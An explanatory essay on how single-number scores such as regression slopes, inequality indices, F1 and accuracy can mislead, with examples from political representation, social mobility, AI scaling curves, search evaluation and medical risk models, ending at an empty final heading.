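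Political scientists often plot the policies of several states, or the votes of several legislators, against what their citizens or constituents want. They fit a straight line and call its slope *responsiveness*. *Congruence* is how closely the policies match what people want. Erikson, Wright and McIver wrote in a 1993 book on the American states that "we often gauge the quality of government by the responsiveness of public policymaking" (quoted in Matsusaka 2010, *Popular Control of Public Policy*).

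Suppose three countries each have three provinces, whose residents want 40, 50 and 60 percent of the transport budget to go to buses.

| | Percent spent on buses | Slope | Correlation | Average distance from what residents want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country P | 10, 50, 90 | 4 | 1 | 20 points |
| Country Q | 45, 50, 55 | 0.5 | 1 | 3.3 points |
| Country R | 70, 80, 90 | 1 | 1 | 30 points |

The correlation is 1 in all three countries. Country P has the steepest slope because spending differs more between its provinces than opinion does. For example, residents who want 40 percent spent on buses get 10. Country Q has the flattest slope but comes closest to what its residents want. A target slope of 1 doesn't help either, because the country that meets it is Country R, which overspends on buses by 30 points in every province.

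Researchers have known about this problem since the 1970s. In 1963, Miller and Stokes had compared the votes of 116 members of Congress with their constituents' attitudes, and interpreted strong correlations as evidence of constituents' influence. Christopher Achen (1978), in *Measuring Representation*, wrote that "correlations are virtually uninterpretable within the framework of democratic theory". Bartels, Clinton and Geer (2013), in *Representation*, point out that a legislature can be more conservative or more liberal than the public as a whole even when the correlation is very strong.

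Achen replaced the correlation with several measures. *Proximity* is how close a representative is to individual citizens, *centrism* is how close the representative is to the average citizen, and responsiveness is the slope. The first two differ because citizens disagree with one another. If $y$ is the representative's position, $x_i$ is what citizen $i$ wants, and $\bar{x}$ and $s_x$ are the mean and standard deviation of what citizens want, then

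$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y - x_i)^2 = (y - \bar{x})^2 + s_x^2.$$

If half the citizens want to spend none of the budget on buses and half want to spend all of it, a policy of spending 50 percent is perfectly centrist but 50 points away from what anyone wants. Achen therefore kept the slope as one of several aspects of representation.

Later studies of Congress mostly used the slope, partly because measuring a distance requires opinion and policy on the same scale, and such data are scarce. Bartels and colleagues, for example, compared a score for how each member of Congress voted with the district's vote for president. These are on different scales, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but a regression works with any two scales. They cautioned that a slope of zero or less is fairly good evidence of poor representation, but a positive slope isn't evidence of good representation, and a very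 steep one may mean that the most liberal and most conservative districts have representatives who are too extreme.

### Comparing states by their slopes

Some researchers also compared slopes between political systems. About half of American states have the *initiative*, which lets citizens propose a law and vote on it without the legislature. To find out whether the initiative brings policy closer to public opinion, researchers regressed policy on opinion separately for states with and without it, and called the group with the steeper slope more responsive. *Problems with a methodology used to evaluate the voter initiative* (Matsusaka, 2001) showed that this inference is invalid, because policy in the steeper group can be further from what people want, as it is in Country P.

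The criticism also applies to studies that find no difference. According to reading notes archived on Wikisum, Lascher, Hagen and Rochlin (1996) scored opinion and policy in each state from liberal to conservative and found that initiatives did not seem to affect how policy reflected opinion. But two groups with the same slope can differ greatly in congruence. For example, countries with a slope of 1 could overspend by 30 points or not at all.

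Researchers could compare the intercepts of the lines as well as their slopes, but Matsusaka argues that each group of states would then have two numbers, with no natural way to decide which pair is better. This is right when opinion and policy are on different scales. If they share a scale, as in the bus example, both lines can be compared with the line on which policy equals opinion, but then a researcher might as well measure the distance between policy and opinion directly.

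Matsusaka avoided the problem by studying ten issues with only two possible outcomes, such as whether a state allows the death penalty. A policy is congruent if most residents prefer it. Across the 50 states, 59 percent of policies were congruent, compared with the 50 percent expected if states had chosen at random. Congruent policies were 18 to 19 percent more likely in states with the initiative. He notes that Lax and Phillips, using a similar approach, found a similar overall level of congruence but estimated different effects for institutions, so the advantage of the initiative is less certain than the low level of congruence.

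*The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) covers 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, law enforcement, health care and education. State policy was highly responsive to opinion on each policy, but it matched the majority's view only half the time. These findings are compatible. Suppose support for a law is 45, 55, 65 and 75 percent in four states, and a state passes the law only when support reaches 70 percent. The slope is positive, because only the state with the most support has the law. But the second and third states lack a law that most of their residents want, so policy matches the majority in two of the four states.

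A constant gap can have a similar effect. Minimum wages are convenient for measuring such a gap because both the policy and people's preferences are in dollars. Simonovits, Guess and Nagler (2019), in *Responsiveness without Representation*, found that states where people wanted a higher minimum wage tended to have one. Yet the legal minimum was lower than residents wanted in every state, by about two dollars on average. The gap was substantially smaller in states with direct democracy. Researchers would have missed the gap if they had measured only the slope.

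Responsiveness over time can mislead in the same way. Matsusaka (2025), in *“Congruence” and “Responsiveness” in the Study of Representation*, imagines two places, A and B, that each have a minimum wage of $11. People in A want $10 and people in B want $8, and then both groups come to want a dollar more. A's government does nothing, and its minimum wage is now exactly what people want. B's government responds perfectly by raising the wage to $12, but that is still $3 more than the $9 its people want.

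### A test on 4,192 votes

A measure that fails in invented examples can still work well in practice if governments like Country P are rare. To test this, Matsusaka needed laws on which both legislators and their constituents had voted. Some states let citizens challenge a new law in a referendum, so he collected 4,192 votes by legislators on 33 such laws in ten states. The laws covered subjects ranging from same-sex marriage to hunting wolves from aeroplanes. He counted a vote as congruent if it matched the majority in the legislator's own district, and 66 percent of votes did.

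He then calculated congruence and the slope for each law in each chamber, giving 66 pairs. The slopes accounted for 0.6 percent of the variation in congruence. In 2003, every vote in California's senate on a health insurance law matched the majority opinion in the senator's district. The slope was 3.93, meaning that a yes vote was about four percentage points more likely with each additional point of public support. On one of the state's 1999 insurance laws, the senate's slope was steeper, at 4.71, but only 38.9 percent of votes matched.

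Some of this scatter is probably noise, because many state senates have only a few dozen members. But the slope also failed in comparisons that used thousands of votes. Congruence was 79.6 percent on laws voters kept and 48.8 percent on laws they repealed, yet the slope was higher for the repealed laws (3.20 versus 2.69).

How the laws reached a referendum helps explain this. A legislature had passed every one of them, so when voters repealed a law, legislators as a group had usually been too favourable to it. Legislators from districts that liked the law more were still more likely to vote for it, which is enough to produce a steep slope. In other comparisons, the slope led to the right conclusion. For example, upper and lower chambers had almost identical congruence, and their slopes didn't differ significantly. Laws that reach a referendum are unusually controversial, so slope and congruence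 might be more closely related for routine legislation, but that would have to be shown before using one as a substitute for the other.

### Influence as a separate problem

The slope is a more natural measure of who influences policy. *Measuring Political Inequality* (Bartels, 2023) distinguishes congruence, which is whether people get what they want, from influence, which is the causal effect of their preferences on what politicians do. A poor citizen who always agrees with a rich one will get the policies she wants as often as the rich one does, even if politicians listen only to the rich one. Bartels concludes from studies in several countries that inequality of influence is common and substantial, while inequality of congruence is generally smaller.

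This distinction helps explain a dispute about American democracy. Gilens and Page (2014) found that policy was more responsive to rich Americans than to poor ones. Matsusaka points out that later studies of the same question found congruence to be about equal for the two groups, if not higher for the poor, and he takes this as a reason for caution about conclusions drawn from responsiveness. But equal congruence doesn't refute Gilens and Page if they were asking about influence, because the poor may have got what they wanted by agreeing with the rich.

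A regression slope doesn't necessarily measure influence. If an outside threat makes both citizens and ministers want more defence spending, spending will rise with public support even if ministers ignore the public. Bartels describes a study of 21 rich democracies by Elkjær and Iversen (2020) in which social spending seemed to follow the preferences of the middle class. The apparent effect disappeared when they accounted for which parties had governed.

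Even if a slope did measure influence, a steeper one wouldn't necessarily be better. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whom Bartels discusses, argues that justice requires citizens to have equal opportunity for influence over political decisions. If average slopes were a good guide to that opportunity, his standard would call for similar slopes for rich and poor citizens, however steep they were. It would rank a system with slopes of 0.3 and 0.3 above one with slopes of 0.9 and 0.4, even though the second responds more to both groups. Someone who also cares about how much power citizens have could reasonably prefer the second.

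### Parents' incomes and children's incomes

Economists measure social mobility with a regression of children's adult income on their parents' income, using the logarithm of both:

$$\ln(\text{child's income}) = a + b\,\ln(\text{parents' income}).$$

The slope $b$ is the *intergenerational income elasticity*. When parental income doubles, the child's expected income on this line is multiplied by $2^b$. With a slope of 0.4,

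$$2^{0.4} \approx 1.32,$$

so a child whose parents earned twice as much as another child's parents can expect about 32 percent more income. A slope of zero means that parents' income doesn't help to predict the child's, and people often treat that as the value a society with equal opportunity would have.

In *Equal Opportunity and Intergenerational Mobility*, John Roemer (2004) argued that equal opportunity doesn't necessarily require a slope of zero between parents' and children's incomes. Parents can help their children through connections to schools and employers. They can also affect their children's skills and beliefs through family life and investment, pass on abilities genetically, and shape what their children want. Someone who objects only to nepotism would try to block the first route and leave the others alone. Making zero the target assumes that equal opportunity requires society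 to cancel out all of these influences, including parents' effects on their children's ambitions. Roemer thought that only a minority of people would endorse this on reflection.

Christopher Jencks and Laura Tach (2006) reached a similar conclusion in *Would Equal Opportunity Mean More Mobility?* They argued that equal opportunity doesn't require a society to eliminate the effects of inherited ability, or of the values children learn from their parents about how much money matters. If a teacher's daughter becomes a teacher because she admires her mother's work, she adds to the resemblance between parents' and children's incomes, though nobody denied her a chance. The slope combines her case with that of a talented child who couldn't afford university.

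The trivial-solution test also counts against treating a slope of zero as the goal. A country that assigned jobs by lottery would have a slope of about zero, but working hard to become a surgeon would not improve a poor child's chance of becoming one.

Other differences between societies don't appear in the slope. Halving every child's income would leave it unchanged, just as a constant error in a forecast does. The slope does rise with income inequality among the children. If the correlation between the logarithms of parents' and children's incomes is 0.4 and log incomes are equally spread in both generations, the slope is 0.4. If the spread of log incomes among the children were 25 percent wider, the slope would be 0.5, even though parents' income predicted children's relative position equally well.

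The slope can still be a useful warning sign. In *Income Inequality, Equality of Opportunity, and Intergenerational Mobility*, Miles Corak (2013) compared fathers' and sons' earnings and put the slope at about 0.15 for Denmark and 0.47 for the United States. On these figures, a son whose father earned twice as much as another's could expect to earn about 11 percent more in Denmark and 39 percent more in the United States. Genes or family values seem unlikely to explain most of such a large difference. Part of it may arise because American employers pay more for the same difference in skill, and people disagree about whether that is acceptable. But the gap is a good reason to check for barriers that the slope can't identify, such as worse schools for poor children in the United States or a lack of money for college.

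A government could therefore reasonably investigate a high slope without promising to reduce it to zero. The target would depend on a view about which advantages parents should be allowed to pass on, so people with different views could set different targets from the same statistics.

### Training curves that cross

AI researchers use slopes to describe how quickly a model improves as they spend more computing power on training it. They often measure a language model by its *loss*, a number that is lower when the model predicts text better. In many experiments, the loss roughly follows a power law, $L = kC^{-b}$, where $C$ is computing power. Taking logarithms gives a straight line:

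$$\ln L = \ln k - b \ln C.$$

The exponent $b$ measures how steep the fall is. A method with a larger exponent gains more from each doubling of computing power, but it isn't necessarily the better method.

Suppose one method has a loss of $4C^{-0.05}$ and another has a loss of $6C^{-0.08}$. Doubling the computing power $C$ cuts the first loss by about 3.4 percent and the second by about 5.4 percent.

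| Computing power | Loss of $4C^{-0.05}$ | Loss of $6C^{-0.08}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 units | 2.83 | 3.45 |
| 740,000 units | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| 100 million units | 1.59 | 1.37 |

The second method has the steeper curve but starts from a much higher loss. The curves cross where $C^{0.03} = 6/4$, which gives

$$C = 1.5^{1/0.03} \approx 740{,}000.$$

A university with 1,000 units to spend should choose the first method, and a company with 100 million should choose the second. Finding the method with the lowest loss for a given budget requires the constant $k$ as well as the exponent.

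*Muon Is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example. It compares two optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training, on language models of several sizes. The fitted loss was $2.608\,C^{-0.054}$ for AdamW, the usual choice, and $2.506\,C^{-0.052}$ for Muon, a newer one. AdamW's curve is slightly steeper, so a ranking by exponent would put it first. But Muon had the lower loss at the sizes tested and needed only about half as much computing power to match AdamW.

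The formulas imply that AdamW would overtake Muon with enough compute, but they give almost no idea how much. The published numbers put the crossing at about 460 million petaflop/s-days, far beyond anything in the experiment. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations per second for a day. The exponents are rounded to three decimal places, so the unrounded difference between them could be anywhere from about 0.001 to 0.003. With the same constants, the crossing could then be anywhere from about 600,000 to 200 million billion petaflop/s-days. Muon's lower loss in the tested range is much better evidence for choosing an optimizer than the difference in exponents.

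The exponent is more useful to a laboratory that plans to train a much larger model and can only afford small trials first. A method that is slightly behind in the trials might be the right choice if its curve is clearly steeper. But the laboratory then has to assume that the curve keeps its shape, and for some kinds of training it doesn't. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied training in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes. They fitted S-shaped curves with one number for the steepness of the rise and another for the ceiling:

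$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R$ is the success rate, $R_0$ is its starting value, $A$ is the ceiling, $B$ is the steepness and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computing power that produces half the possible gain. They found that several common design choices mainly changed how efficiently the training used computing power, while others changed the ceiling. They also warned that a method that looks better with little computing power can be worse with a lot. If one method rises steeply to a ceiling of 50 percent and another rises slowly to 60 percent, a laboratory with enough computing power should choose the slower one.

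### When a steeper slope is what people want

A sensor's *sensitivity* is also a slope, the change in its output for each unit of change in whatever it measures. Suppose one electronic thermometer produces 10 more millivolts for each degree and another produces 1 more millivolt. With a meter that reads to the nearest millivolt, an engineer can detect a change of about a tenth of a degree with the first thermometer, but only about one degree with the second. The steeper slope is better for detecting small changes in temperature.

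The slope works as a score here because the problem determines which slopes are better and because the features the slope omits matter less. A thermometer that reads 30 degrees too high at every temperature is easy to correct once its owner knows the error, whereas the residents of Country R can't recover money their provinces have already spent on buses.

Even for sensors, higher sensitivity isn't always better. An amplifier that multiplies the output by ten makes the slope ten times steeper, but it also multiplies random fluctuations in the output by ten, so it doesn't help if those fluctuations were hiding the small changes. A steeper slope can also narrow the range a sensor can measure. If a circuit can handle 5 volts, a sensor that produces 10 millivolts per degree can cover 500 degrees, while one that produces 500 millivolts per degree can cover only 10. The second might suit an incubator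 but not an oven.

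## How the formula decides which solution counts as better

If one thermometer is more sensitive and another covers a wider range, two engineers who want both qualities can agree on every measurement and still disagree about which thermometer is better. Most scores have a similar problem because they combine several quantities into one number. The formula gives each quantity a weight, whether or not anyone chose it deliberately. Economists have studied what such weights imply for measures of income inequality, and much of what they found also applies to AI evaluation.

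### Three people's incomes

Two invented villages, Ashby and Barton, each have three earners and a mean income of 12 thousand a year. The incomes are 5, 15 and 16 thousand in Ashby, and 8, 8 and 20 thousand in Barton. People who agree that less inequality is better can still disagree about which village has less of it.

The most familiar measure, the *Gini index*, adds up the gaps between people's incomes and compares them with the mean. If $y_i$ is the income of person $i$, $n$ is the number of people and $\mu$ is the mean, then

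$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |y_i - y_j|}{2n^2\mu}.$$

The gaps in Ashby are 10, 11 and 1. The formula counts each gap twice, so the index is 44/216, or 0.204. Barton's gaps of 0, 12 and 12 give 48/216, or 0.222. An index of zero means perfect equality, so Ashby is more equal by this measure.

Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, took another route. His index uses the *equally distributed equivalent*, the income that would produce the same social welfare as the actual distribution if everybody received it. The index is the proportion by which this income falls short of the mean:

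$$A_\varepsilon = 1 - \frac{1}{\mu}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i^{\,1-\varepsilon}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}}.$$

*Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) calls $\varepsilon$ the "relative inequality aversion" of the judge. At zero, only total income matters, and higher values give more weight to the poor. (At exactly 1, the geometric mean replaces the expression in brackets.) With an aversion of 2, the equally distributed equivalent is 9.11 in Ashby and 10 in Barton. The index is therefore 0.241 for Ashby and 0.167 for Barton, so Barton counts as more equal.

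The Gini index and Atkinson's formula disagree because they weight gains and losses differently. If Barton's incomes changed into Ashby's, the poorest person would lose 3, the middle person would gain 7 and the richest would lose 4. With three people and a fixed total, ranking by the Gini index amounts to giving each unit of income a weight of 5 if it goes to the poorest person, 3 if it goes to the middle one and 1 if it goes to the richest. The middle person's gain is then worth 21 and the two losses together are worth 19, so the change counts as an improvement. With Atkinson's formula and an aversion of 2, a small amount of extra income for someone who earns $y$ has a weight proportional to $1/y^2$. It counts nine times as much for someone who earns 5 as for someone who earns 15, and the poorest person's loss outweighs the middle person's gain. With an aversion below about 0.19, Atkinson's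 formula would also rank Ashby as more equal.

### Describing inequality and ranking by it

In *On Economic Inequality* (1973), Amartya Sen separated descriptive measures of inequality, which he called objective, from normative ones. Descriptive measures, such as the variance and the Gini index, show how spread out incomes are. Normative measures use a view of social welfare to calculate how much welfare is lost when incomes are unequal. Atkinson's index was designed to be normative. Under Sen's division, an economist can report Ashby's Gini index of 0.204 as a fact about its incomes.

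Atkinson argues that anyone who uses an index to call one distribution better than another takes a view about whose gains matter more, even if they have never thought about it. People who rank these villages by the Gini index, for example, accept the weights 5, 3 and 1. When Atkinson applied his own index to international data, the ranking of countries depended heavily on the aversion to inequality he chose. He concluded that economists should specify their view of social welfare directly, so that the value judgment behind the ranking is explicit. In Nagel's terms, choosing the aversion is an appraising judgment, and calculating the index for a given aversion is a characterizing one.

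Aaberge (2017), a tribute by seventeen authors, describes the 1970 article as the starting point for the modern analysis of inequality, but notes that Kolm had independently advanced similar ideas. Sen (1999), in his Nobel lecture, treats the assessment of inequality as part of a general theory for evaluating and choosing between social possibilities.

Headline figures for the United Kingdom still use the Gini index, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Getting the measure of inequality* (2022). It gives grounds for arguing that inequality is higher, and has risen more, than conventional approaches indicate, and it examines the degree of aversion to inequality among other issues. Keeping a familiar index lets people compare this year's figure with one from decades ago, but it doesn't justify the index's weights. Fine writes in *A Note on the Relationship between Additive Separability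 and Decomposability* that settling on one measure for practical reasons involves "a certain degree of arbitrary ethical judgement".

Besides the level of aversion to inequality, Atkinson's formula reflects a judgment that only relative income gaps matter. If everybody's income doubles, the index stays the same, even though the gap between Ashby's richest and poorest people grows from 11 thousand to 22 thousand. Someone who cares about absolute gaps would reject the index at every level of aversion.

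### When the weights don't matter

A *Lorenz curve* plots the share of total income that the poorest tenth of people receive, then the poorest fifth, and so on up to everybody. Under perfect equality the curve is a straight diagonal line, and inequality makes it bend below that line. The table adds a third village, Colby, with the same total income.

| | Incomes | Share of poorest third | Share of poorest two thirds | Gini | Atkinson, aversion 1 | Atkinson, aversion 2 |
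|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 5, 15, 16 | 13.9% | 55.6% | 0.204 | 0.114 | 0.241 |
| Barton | 8, 8, 20 | 22.2% | 44.4% | 0.222 | 0.095 | 0.167 |
| Colby | 8, 12, 16 | 22.2% | 55.6% | 0.148 | 0.039 | 0.077 |

The curves for Ashby and Barton cross because Barton's poorest third has a larger share than Ashby's, but its poorest two thirds have a smaller one. Colby's curve is never below either of them. Moving 3 thousand from Ashby's middle person to its poorest would produce Colby's distribution, and so would moving 4 thousand from Barton's richest person to one of the others. Hugh Dalton argued in *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes*, half a century before Atkinson, that a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one reduces inequality unless it is large enough to reverse their positions.

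Atkinson showed that the curves are sometimes enough to rank two distributions without choosing a level of aversion. If the distributions have the same total and one curve is never below the other, every view of social welfare that counts Dalton's transfers as improvements ranks them the same way. If the curves cross, two such views can rank them differently. So people who accept Dalton's principle can rank Colby first without discussing weights, but they need weights to choose between Ashby and Barton. Ranking Colby first still depends on a value judgment, since someone who cared only about total income would consider all three tied.

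### The average user and the worst-served user

Researchers usually compare search engines by scoring each query's results and averaging the scores. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (Diaz, 2024) argues that this average assumes a utilitarian view, in which a gain for one user can make up for an equal loss to another. The paper contrasts this view with the principle of equal access in librarians' codes of ethics, and with the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which evaluates an arrangement by how well the worst-off person does under it.

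An engine that scores 1, 0 and 0 for three users has a higher average (0.33) than one that scores 0.3 for each of them (0.30), although the first engine is useless to two of the three. The next table uses other scores from Diaz's examples.

| | Users' scores | Average | Geometric mean | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine P | 1, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Engine Q | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
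| Engine R | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The average ranks the engines P, Q, R, the geometric mean ranks them Q, P, R, and the worst score ranks them Q, R, P. Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent equals the average when inequality aversion is 0 and the geometric mean when it is 1. It approaches the worst score as the aversion rises without limit.

The TREC search tests have used the geometric mean to draw attention to queries that systems handle badly. A single score of zero would make the geometric mean zero, so the evaluators replaced zeros with 0.00001. The replacement value determines how much an improvement on a zero score counts. Raising one query's score from 0.00001 to 0.001 improves the geometric mean as much as raising another's from 0.01 to 1, because each change multiplies a score by 100.

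Comparing engines only by their worst score produces many ties, because almost every engine fails completely on something. In one 2021 TREC task, 83% of the entries tied. Diaz therefore recommends *leximin*, which compares the worst scores, then the second-worst if those are equal, and so on until it finds a difference. Across several TREC tests, leximin ranked some entries far from their positions by average score, for example moving them from 6th to 36th and from 31st to 9th. On a 2004 test with 110 entries and 249 queries, the rank correlation between the two orders was 0.474, so they disagreed on roughly a quarter of all pairs of entries.

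Leximin also gives the worst-served user a priority that few people would accept without limit. It would count a change as an improvement if it raised that user's score from 0.10 to 0.11 and lowered 999 other users' scores from 0.9 to 0.2. One mislabelled query could also decide a whole comparison. Diaz suggests softening the rule by averaging over small groups of neighbouring scores, and he presents pessimistic evaluation as an addition to averages rather than a replacement. Using both seems right for a public library's search engine, where the typical visitor and the worst-served one both matter. Diaz accepts that averages may suit a company whose revenue tracks them.

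Averaging and leximin always agree when each customer's problem is either solved or not, so the assistant that solved 710 out of 1,000 problems beats the one that solved 620 under both rules.

A measure of equality shouldn't be the only score. The Gini index ranks an engine that scores 0.5 for all three users above one that scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, even though the second is better for one user and worse for none.

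### Improving on every measure at once

Weights also appear when researchers combine different measures of the same system. A spam filter needs high recall, but it also needs high *precision*, the share of flagged messages that really are spam. The usual way to combine precision $P$ and recall $R$ is the F-measure:

$$F_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha/P + (1-\alpha)/R}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight on precision. Setting it to 0.5 gives the harmonic mean of precision and recall, known as *F1*. This is the same calculation as Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent with an inequality aversion of 2, with these two scores in place of two people's incomes. F1 heavily penalizes an imbalance between precision and recall. A filter with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.5 but an F1 of 0.18.

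In *Combining Evaluation Metrics via the Unanimous Improvement Ratio* (2014), Amigó, Gonzalo and colleagues point out that most researchers set $\alpha$, the weight on precision, to 0.5 without justifying it. In one paper they examined from a 2009 conference, on detecting opinions in text, the baseline had a precision of 30.5 and a recall of 86.6, and another method had 34.9 and 71.9. That method won with an F1 of 47.0 against 45.1, but the baseline wins if $\alpha$ falls below about 0.36.

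In one task, systems sort web pages about people who share a name, such as John Smith, into one group per person. A user would probably rather skip a few irrelevant pages than search several groups for the right ones. A company that offers the service might worry more about being sued for mixing up a doctor with a criminal. When the formula gave equal weight to keeping different people apart and keeping each person's pages together, putting every page in its own group scored higher than eight of the 16 real systems. When the weight on keeping different people apart fell to 0.2, this strategy came last, and the system in fourth place dropped to fourteenth. One system came first under both weightings.

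To identify differences that don't depend on the weights, Amigó and colleagues count the test cases on which one system is at least as good as the other on every measure. For systems $a$ and $b$, the *Unanimous Improvement Ratio* is

$$\text{UIR}(a,b) = \frac{N(a \ge b) - N(b \ge a)}{N},$$

where $N$ is the total number of cases and $N(a \ge b)$ is the number on which $a$ is at least as good as $b$ on every measure. In their ten-case example, $a$ is better in four cases, $b$ is better in two, and they have identical results in two. In the other two, one has better precision and the other better recall. The identical cases count for both systems, so the ratio is $(6-4)/10 = 0.2$.

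The size of a system's lead on F1, which weights the two measures equally, was a poor guide to whether the system was better on both. The average difference in F1 was 0.12 for pairs in which one system was better on both measures and 0.13 for the other pairs. The ratio separated the two groups more clearly, averaging 0.53 for the first and 0.14 for the second. It was also better than the size of the lead at predicting which differences would hold up on other collections of web pages. This mattered because only 18% of the pairs had the same winner on all three collections. This evidence comes from one kind of task, and other tasks may be less sensitive to the weights.

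The ratio can't replace a ranking. It ignores the size of each difference, so a case where a system gains a lot of precision and loses a little recall doesn't count in that system's favor. It can also leave systems unranked. If $a$ scores 0.5 on both measures, $b$ scores 0.6 and 0.4, and $c$ scores 0.45 on both, then $a$ is clearly better than $c$, but $b$ can't be placed above or below either. Amigó and colleagues proved that no complete ranking can be independent of the weights, and the same problem arises when Lorenz curves cross.

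Unanimity also depends on a value judgment, because somebody has to decide which measures count. A system that improves precision and recall but doubles the running time is unanimously better only if speed is not one of the measures. *Metritocracy* (Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues, 2025) studies the related problem of how to choose a small set of metrics to represent a large one. BIG-bench Lite, for example, keeps 24 of more than 200 tests of language models. If each place in the smaller set stands for ten metrics, one of the paper's rules guarantees that a model that comes first on 23 of 100 metrics also comes first on at least two in the smaller set. This stops the selection from ignoring a group of metrics, but if half of the original 100 tested arithmetic, a representative selection would also lean towards arithmetic.

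### What each kind of error costs

For a system that makes yes-or-no decisions, the weights can often be expressed as costs. If $FN$ is the share of all cases that the system misses, $FP$ is the share that are false alarms, and $c_{FN}$ and $c_{FP}$ are what each error costs, then

$$\text{expected cost} = c_{FN} \times FN + c_{FP} \times FP.$$

*Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation* (Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana, 2022) gives the example of a factory that sorts electronic components by how long they will last. The short-lasting ones provide more power and go into expensive devices, but they cause severe damage in devices that need a long-lasting component. Half of the factory's components are of each type, and it tries two classifiers to sort them.

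| Component and label | Gain per component | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lasting, labelled long | +$15 | 27% | 43% |
| Long-lasting, labelled short | −$35 | 23% | 7% |
| Short-lasting, labelled short | +$165 | 35% | 32% |
| Short-lasting, labelled long | −$335 | 15% | 18% |
| **Accuracy** | | 62% | 75% |
| **Average gain** | | +$3.50 | −$3.50 |

Classifier B has better accuracy and a better F1, 0.77 against 0.59. The developers recommend it, but it loses money. The average gain multiplies each share by the matching sum of money. For A, this is

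$$15(0.27) - 35(0.23) + 165(0.35) - 335(0.15) = 3.50.$$

Mislabelling a short-lasting component costs \$500, because the factory loses the \$165 it would have gained and pays \$335. Mislabelling a long-lasting one costs \$50. The expected cost of errors per component is \$86.50 for A and \$93.50 for B, because A makes fewer of the expensive errors, even though it makes more errors overall. The two classifiers would break even if mislabelling a short-lasting component cost about 5.3 times as much as mislabelling a long-lasting one, but here it costs 10 times as much.

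A metric that measures only the worse error, such as the share of short-lasting components labelled correctly, avoids this arithmetic but can rank the worse classifier higher. That share is 70% for A and 64% for B, so A scores higher. Suppose the gains for long-lasting components were +\$45 and −\$65 instead. The ratio of the costs would then be about 4.5, so mislabelling a short-lasting component would still be the worse error, but B would earn \$7.30 per component against A's \$4.70.

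The same percentages could describe a test for two types of tumour, with months of life in place of dollars. In Dyrland and colleagues' medical version, patients would live seven months longer on average with A, even though A is less accurate.

They conclude that the only acceptable way to compare classifiers is to multiply the share of each outcome by its value, or *utility*, and add up the results. Accuracy fits this rule for problems in which both kinds of error cost the same. F1 doesn't fit any problem exactly, because the exchange rate between errors changes with the score. For a fixed number of real cases, finding one more of them makes up for

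$$\frac{2 - F_1}{F_1}$$

extra false alarms. That is three false alarms when F1 is 0.5, but only one and a half when it is 0.8. The value of finding a patient's tumour shouldn't depend on how many other tumours the classifier has found.

The harm an error does can depend on the total number of errors, however. If a hospital alarm goes off so often that nurses stop responding, each additional false alarm does more harm than the one before, so a fixed weight per error doesn't describe the harm properly. Such cases need a better account of the consequences, which F1's exchange rate doesn't provide because it isn't based on how nurses respond to alarms.

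### Why F1 failed both medical criteria

In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) assessed 32 measures for models that estimate a patient's risk of a condition. They asked whether each measure was proper and whether it had a clear focus.

A measure is *proper* if, on average, no set of predicted risks can get a better value than the correct risks. It is strictly proper if only the correct risks get the best value, and semi-proper if some incorrect ones can tie with them. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and what happened (1 if the patient has the condition, 0 if not), is strictly proper. If the true risk is $p$ and the model predicts $q$, the expected score is

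$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is lowest when $q = p$. The average absolute difference has an expected value of

$$p(1-q) + (1-p)q = p + q(1-2p).$$

If a patient's true risk is 30%, this is lowest when the model predicts zero. A model that predicted zero risk for every such patient would therefore score better than one that correctly predicted 30%.

A measure has a clear focus if it assesses only statistical performance, such as how well a model separates patients with and without the condition, or if it evaluates decisions and properly includes the costs of errors. Seventeen of the 32 measures were proper and had a clear focus, including the area under the curve (AUC), the Brier score and expected cost. Twelve were improper but had a clear focus. Two, including the area under the precision-recall curve, failed only the focus criterion. F1 was the only measure that failed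 both criteria.

Van Calster and colleagues illustrate the measures with ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often recommend more extensive surgery when the risk is at least 10%. A threshold of $t$ implies that the harm of one unnecessary operation is $t/(1-t)$ times the benefit of one necessary operation. At 10%, the ratio is one ninth, so doctors accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each malignant tumour they treat.

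In a test on 894 women, ADNEX put 414 of the 434 women with malignant tumours above the threshold, along with 164 of the 460 with benign ones, giving an F1 of 0.82. At that F1, the exchange rate above is only about 1.4 unnecessary operations for each malignant tumour, so classifying one more woman as high risk raises F1 only if her risk is above about 41%. If a woman's risk is 20%, predicting it correctly leads to the recommended surgery but tends to lower the model's F1, and a model that wrongly put her risk at 5% would tend to score higher. F1 is therefore improper at the threshold that doctors use. Accuracy is too, because four out of five women with a 20% risk have benign tumours.

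In the test data, for example, ADNEX had underestimated the risks, and 23% more women had malignant tumours than it predicted. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the predictions, every strictly proper measure improved, but F1, accuracy and most of the other measures that summarize classifications got markedly worse.

F1 fails on focus because it leaves out the true negatives, the women with benign tumours whom the model correctly spares from more extensive surgery. Adding 10,000 more of these women would leave F1 at 0.82. Ignoring them amounts to a judgment about what matters, made without stating how bad each kind of error is. The score also depends on which outcome the researchers call the event. If they had chosen benign tumours instead of malignant ones, the same classifications would have produced an F1 of 0.76.

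### When nobody knows the costs

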